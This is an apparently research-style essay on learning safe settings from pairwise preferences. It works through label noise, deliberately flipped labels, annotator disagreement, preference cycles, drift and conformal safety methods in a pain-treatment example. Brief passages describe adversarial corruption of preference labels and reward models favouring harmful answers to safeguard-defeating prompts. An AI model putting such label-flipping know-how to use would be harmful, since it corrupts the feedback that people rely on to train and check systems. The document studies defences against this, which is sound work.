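Randomness alone does not cause this error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The predicted scaling trend still persisted because the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model. *RoDiF* (2026) similarly states that the Bradley–Terry model captures genuine ambiguity between two options but not annotators' mistakes.

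The clinician could add the 10% to the model, perhaps after estimating it from duels with an obvious answer. This removes the bias but does not recover the lost information. After 1,000 duels with a win rate of 0.944, the corrected gap could still be any value above about 3.7.

Random answers distort a constraint on win rates less than one on utility gaps, because coin flips in 10% of duels shift a win rate by at most 0.05. The preference score of Deb and colleagues is a win rate, but their algorithm for linear utilities certifies it through fitted gaps. Suppose utility depends on one feature and nearly all duels so far were between settings 5 units of utility apart. Every fitted gap is then 56% of its true size, so a gap certified to be at most 0.56 could actually be 1. In the earlier worked example, the learner would certify a score of at least 0.36 for a setting with such a gap, when its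 true score is 0.27.

### Deliberately false answers

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) lists inattention, inexperience, bias, unclear context and malicious falsification as reasons for corrupted labels. False answers that all favour one option do more damage than random ones. In the earlier calculation, a setting passed if it won 330 of 600 duels against an anchor at the limit. A setting 0.2 units below the limit would win about 270, so 60 false answers would be enough for it to pass.

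The clinician could guard against this by assuming that up to 10% of answers are false and requiring a win rate 10 percentage points higher. But then no number of duels could reliably certify a setting less than 0.4 units above the limit, even if every answer were honest.

Most of the theory on corrupted comparisons concerns regret. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study an adversary who sees both the chosen pair and the true answer, and can reverse up to C answers. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which the model is very uncertain, since a false answer there could shift the estimates most. Its regret is of order

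d√T/κ + dC/κ,

up to logarithmic factors. With three features and utilities that differ by at most 2, each false answer adds about 29 to the bound, ignoring constants. If 10% of replies are coin flips, about 5% are false, so C grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer shows that the average loss shrinks. The bound covers the worst case, however, and random mistakes usually do less harm.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) adds late answers and features that become visible only after the choice. Both could occur if a patient reports on a setting the next day. The regret bound again grows in proportion to C, and a lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable. For fixed datasets, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best guarantees in related problems worsen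 in proportion to the corrupted share of the data.

None of these bounds limits how harmful an individual option may be. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) warns that corrupted feedback can lead to unsafe medical treatments, but low regret would not rule out such treatments. One could apply Di and colleagues' weighting to a safety certificate, but the certificate would need wider confidence intervals and a trustworthy limit on C.

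### When people disagree

A clinician who wants a default setting for new patients might pool comparisons from many people. Suppose a new setting is 1 unit better than the old one for 80% of patients and 5 units worse for the other 20%, who find it painful. With one comparison per patient, the new setting wins

0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−5) = 58.6%

of the time. The program infers that it is 0.35 units better, although its average utility is 0.2 units lower. If the minority's loss were 10 units instead of 5, the win rate would still be 58.5%.

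Whether a constraint detects the problem depends on how it combines patients' pain levels. Suppose the new setting causes a pain level of 2 in the majority and 8 in the minority.

| Constraint | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at least 45% of pooled duels with the old setting | 58.6% | Passes |
| Average pain at most 4 | 3.2 | Passes |
| At most 5% of patients above pain level 4 | 20% | Fails |
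| Average pain in the worst tenth at most 4 | 8 | Fails |
| Pain at most 4 for every patient | 8 for some | Fails |

The last three constraints require a pain report from each patient tested. A small sample can be enough, since among 14 patients chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one belongs to the minority. Comparisons can also reveal the split if the clinician records who gave them and asks each person several times. In ten duels, most of the minority would choose the old setting every time, while almost nobody in the majority would.

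*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. It proves that when the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores, which give no extra weight to people who would suffer badly from an option.

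In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to omit information that a minority badly needs. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank options correctly by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but a setting that hurts only some patients violates that condition.

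The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues has the same weakness, because its cost model learns from comparisons that different annotators made.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number, then scoring the response by the low end of that range. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The best model that scored by the low end preferred it on 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. A model trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone preferred the harmful response on 3.7% of the prompts, but it was useless for judging helpfulness.

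*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses a set of reward functions instead of a range and reports a lower rate of such errors than one version of this method.

These experiments studied safety, but they tested reward models rather than trained chatbots and produced no certificate. The hidden context was which question the annotators were answering. Developers can record that, as Safe RLHF does, but disagreement between people who answer the same question is harder to remove.

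### When there is no best option

Disagreement can also produce cycles. Suppose one patient ranks three settings A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each patient is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This leaves no best option for Deb and colleagues' preference score to use as a reference.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose comparing options with a random mixture instead. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w(a) such that, for every option b,

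Σ w(a) × P(a beats b) ≥ ½.

In other words, an option drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half its duels against any fixed opponent. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%. The von Neumann winner chooses A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Against A, for example, it wins

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5.

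Such a mixture always exists. Dudík and colleagues treat the duels as a game in which two players each choose an option and the winner of the duel scores a point. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a random mixture of options that does at least as well as the opponent on average, whatever the opponent chooses.

They tested how often a single best option exists by drawing subsets of 136 methods for ranking search results and simulating users' clicks. The chance that one method beat all the others fell rapidly as the subsets grew. In over a million samples, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five methods, and it usually used one or three. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adopts a version of the von Neumann winner as its target for learning from human feedback.

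A safety score could be an option's probability of beating a random draw from this mixture. No option could score above ½, and every option in the mixture would score exactly ½, so the scale would keep the fixed point that Deb and colleagues' score relies on. A Borda score has no such fixed point, because adding several terrible settings to the list raises the score of a merely bad one.

Deb and colleagues leave the use of such a score in their algorithms open. It would raise at least three difficulties:

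- **The mixture can be unstable.** If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time, the mixture is equal. Raising C's win rate over A to 53% raises B's share from 33% to 60%. A setting that beats A and C 40% of the time and B 10% of the time would then score 0.22 instead of 0.30. Measuring one of these win rates to within a percentage point takes about 18,000 duels by Hoeffding's inequality, so a certificate would have to hold for every mixture compatible with the data.
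- **Gaps no longer add up.** Without utilities, results for A against B and B against C do not determine how A does against C. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, each of which may need its own data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also gives a rate that grows with the square of the number of options for any departure from Bradley–Terry. However, its formula calls for more comparisons as the departure shrinks, which makes it a poor guide to the cost of a small misfit.
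- **The mixture may contain harmful options.** It reflects what people prefer, so a setting that relieves pain well but causes damage could be part of it.

A simpler constraint would require each new setting to beat the old one at least 45% of the time. Checking this takes only enough direct duels with the old setting, without assuming that a best option exists or that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

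### When the patient changes

Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe the usual assumption that each pair's win probability stays fixed. A patient's recovery during treatment can violate this assumption. Suppose setting A starts 1 unit above the old setting and wins 73% of 200 duels. As the patient improves, A falls to 1 unit below the old setting and wins only 27% of the next 100. Its overall win rate is 58%, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 50.6%, so the learner would still certify A as better than the old setting.

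Using only the latest 100 duels would reveal the change, but by the earlier calculation, that is too few to certify an advantage much below 0.5.

If every setting becomes worse by the same amount, the patient has moved from the high world to the low one, but comparisons between current settings stay the same. The decline would show up only in an absolute measurement, or in a duel that happened to span a sudden change.

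Some algorithms limit regret when preferences change, as some do when answers are false. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives a regret bound of order √(KT) for K options, even if the win probabilities change arbitrarily from round to round. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) covers changing preferences in multi-step tasks, but it measures regret against the best fixed policy, and a fixed policy may suit a recovering patient poorly. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) gives regret bounds that grow with the amount of drift, but it does not cover duels.

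Researchers have studied safety under drift with numerical readings. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes the area as under-explored. In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), the model becomes less certain about each measurement as it ages, and tests with a gradually changing system produced no constraint violations. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) assumes that one backup controller stays safe under all conditions, so the learner can switch to it when others become unsafe. A patient's old setting could serve as the backup only if it stays safe during recovery.

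### When the assumed range or smoothness is wrong

Deb and colleagues' method requires the largest possible utility gap to be known in advance. If the clinician assumes 2 and the truth is 4, the confidence intervals are about six times too narrow, because their width depends on the slope of the σ curve at the largest gap. Assuming 0.5 would be even worse, because the gap certificate could then never exceed 0.5, and the learner in the worked example would accept its first candidate before the patient had answered any questions.

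Careless answers make this mistake hard to notice. If 10% of answers are coin flips, the inferred gap between two settings levels off at 2.94, so the data would appear to support an assumed range of 3 even if some settings were 10 units apart.

Methods that measure safety directly can also fail when their model assumes safety varies more smoothly than it does. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees: via Online Conformal Prediction*, ran SafeOpt with a Gaussian process that assumed safety varied over distances three times as long as it did. SafeOpt aims for no unsafe trials, but in runs of 50 trials its running share of unsafe trials stayed above 30% for a considerable period. SafeOpt ran no unsafe trials when it had the right model and a correct bound on the safety function's irregularity.

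### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, SAFE-BOCP, uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a model's uncertainty according to how its predictions turn out. The clinician chooses a tolerated share of unsafe trials, say 10 in 100, and the learner becomes more cautious whenever it is using up this allowance too quickly. It works as follows:

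1. After each trial, the learner records 1 if the setting was unsafe and 0 if it was safe.
2. It adds η × (record − a) to a running total called the excess. Here η sets how strongly the learner reacts, and a is slightly below the tolerated share.
3. It converts the excess into the multiplier β that SafeOpt uses for its safety margin. An excess of 0 or less gives β = 0, and an excess of 1 or more makes β infinite, which leaves only the settings known to be safe at the start.

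With 100 trials, η = 2 and a starting excess of 0, a is 0.086. An unsafe trial adds 1.83 to the excess and a safe one subtracts 0.17. The table covers a case in which the first trial is unsafe and the next eleven are safe.

| Trial | Excess before the trial | β | Settings allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Any with predicted pain within the limit |
| 2 to 6 | 1.83, falling to 1.14 | Infinite | Safe seed only |
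| 7 | 0.97 | 2.2 | Large safety margin required |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.3 | Moderate margin |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.6 | Small margin |
| 13 | Below 0 | 0 | As in trial 1 |

If the safety readings contain no noise, at most 10 of the 100 trials can be unsafe, whatever the safety function. Once the excess reaches 1, the learner cannot cause another violation until enough safe trials have brought it back down. A poor model makes the search less efficient, but the guarantee still holds. The argument also holds if the patient changes over time, provided the seed stays safe.

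Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any positive tolerated share, but the proof holds only when *a* is at least zero. In this example, that means allowing at least 1.5 unsafe trials per run, so a clinician who can accept none cannot use the method. The method also limits the number of violations but not their severity, so all ten could be excruciating.

In the test with the wrong smoothness, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its tolerated share of 30% and reached 97.5% of the best possible value, while SafeOpt reached 94.5%.

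When readings are noisy, the learner counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading is well below the limit. Suppose pain reports have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the guarantee must hold with 95% probability over 100 trials. The learner then has to count any report above about 2.4 as violating the limit of 4. A seed with a true pain level of 2 would exceed 2.4 in about a quarter of trials, far above the tolerated 10%, so the learner would soon be confined to the seed, which would keep the patient safe but end the search.

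### Whether comparisons could supply the feedback

Adjusting β requires only a yes-or-no record, so a patient's safety labels could replace the pain score. If the patient failed to report one in five unsafe trials, the ten recorded violations would correspond to about 12.5 real ones. This failure is much less serious than the one in the opening example, where careless answers let every setting pass.

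Comparisons do not provide such a record. For an absolute limit, no adjustment rule can help, because duels have the same outcomes in the high and low worlds. For a limit relative to the old setting, a single duel is a very unreliable signal. A setting 1 unit below the old one still wins 27% of duels against it, and an equally good setting loses half. A learner that counted every loss as a violation would exceed a 10% allowance even if it compared the old setting with itself.

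The learner could instead control the share of duels that new settings lose to the old one, a share it observes directly. It could aim for at most 60%, and whenever the share rose too high, show the old setting twice and record the result as a coin flip. This rule would not need the Bradley–Terry model, but it would limit only how often patients prefer the old setting, not how strongly. Four duels of the old setting against itself and one against a terrible setting give an expected loss rate of 60%, so the rule would let the patient feel the terrible setting in one duel out of five.
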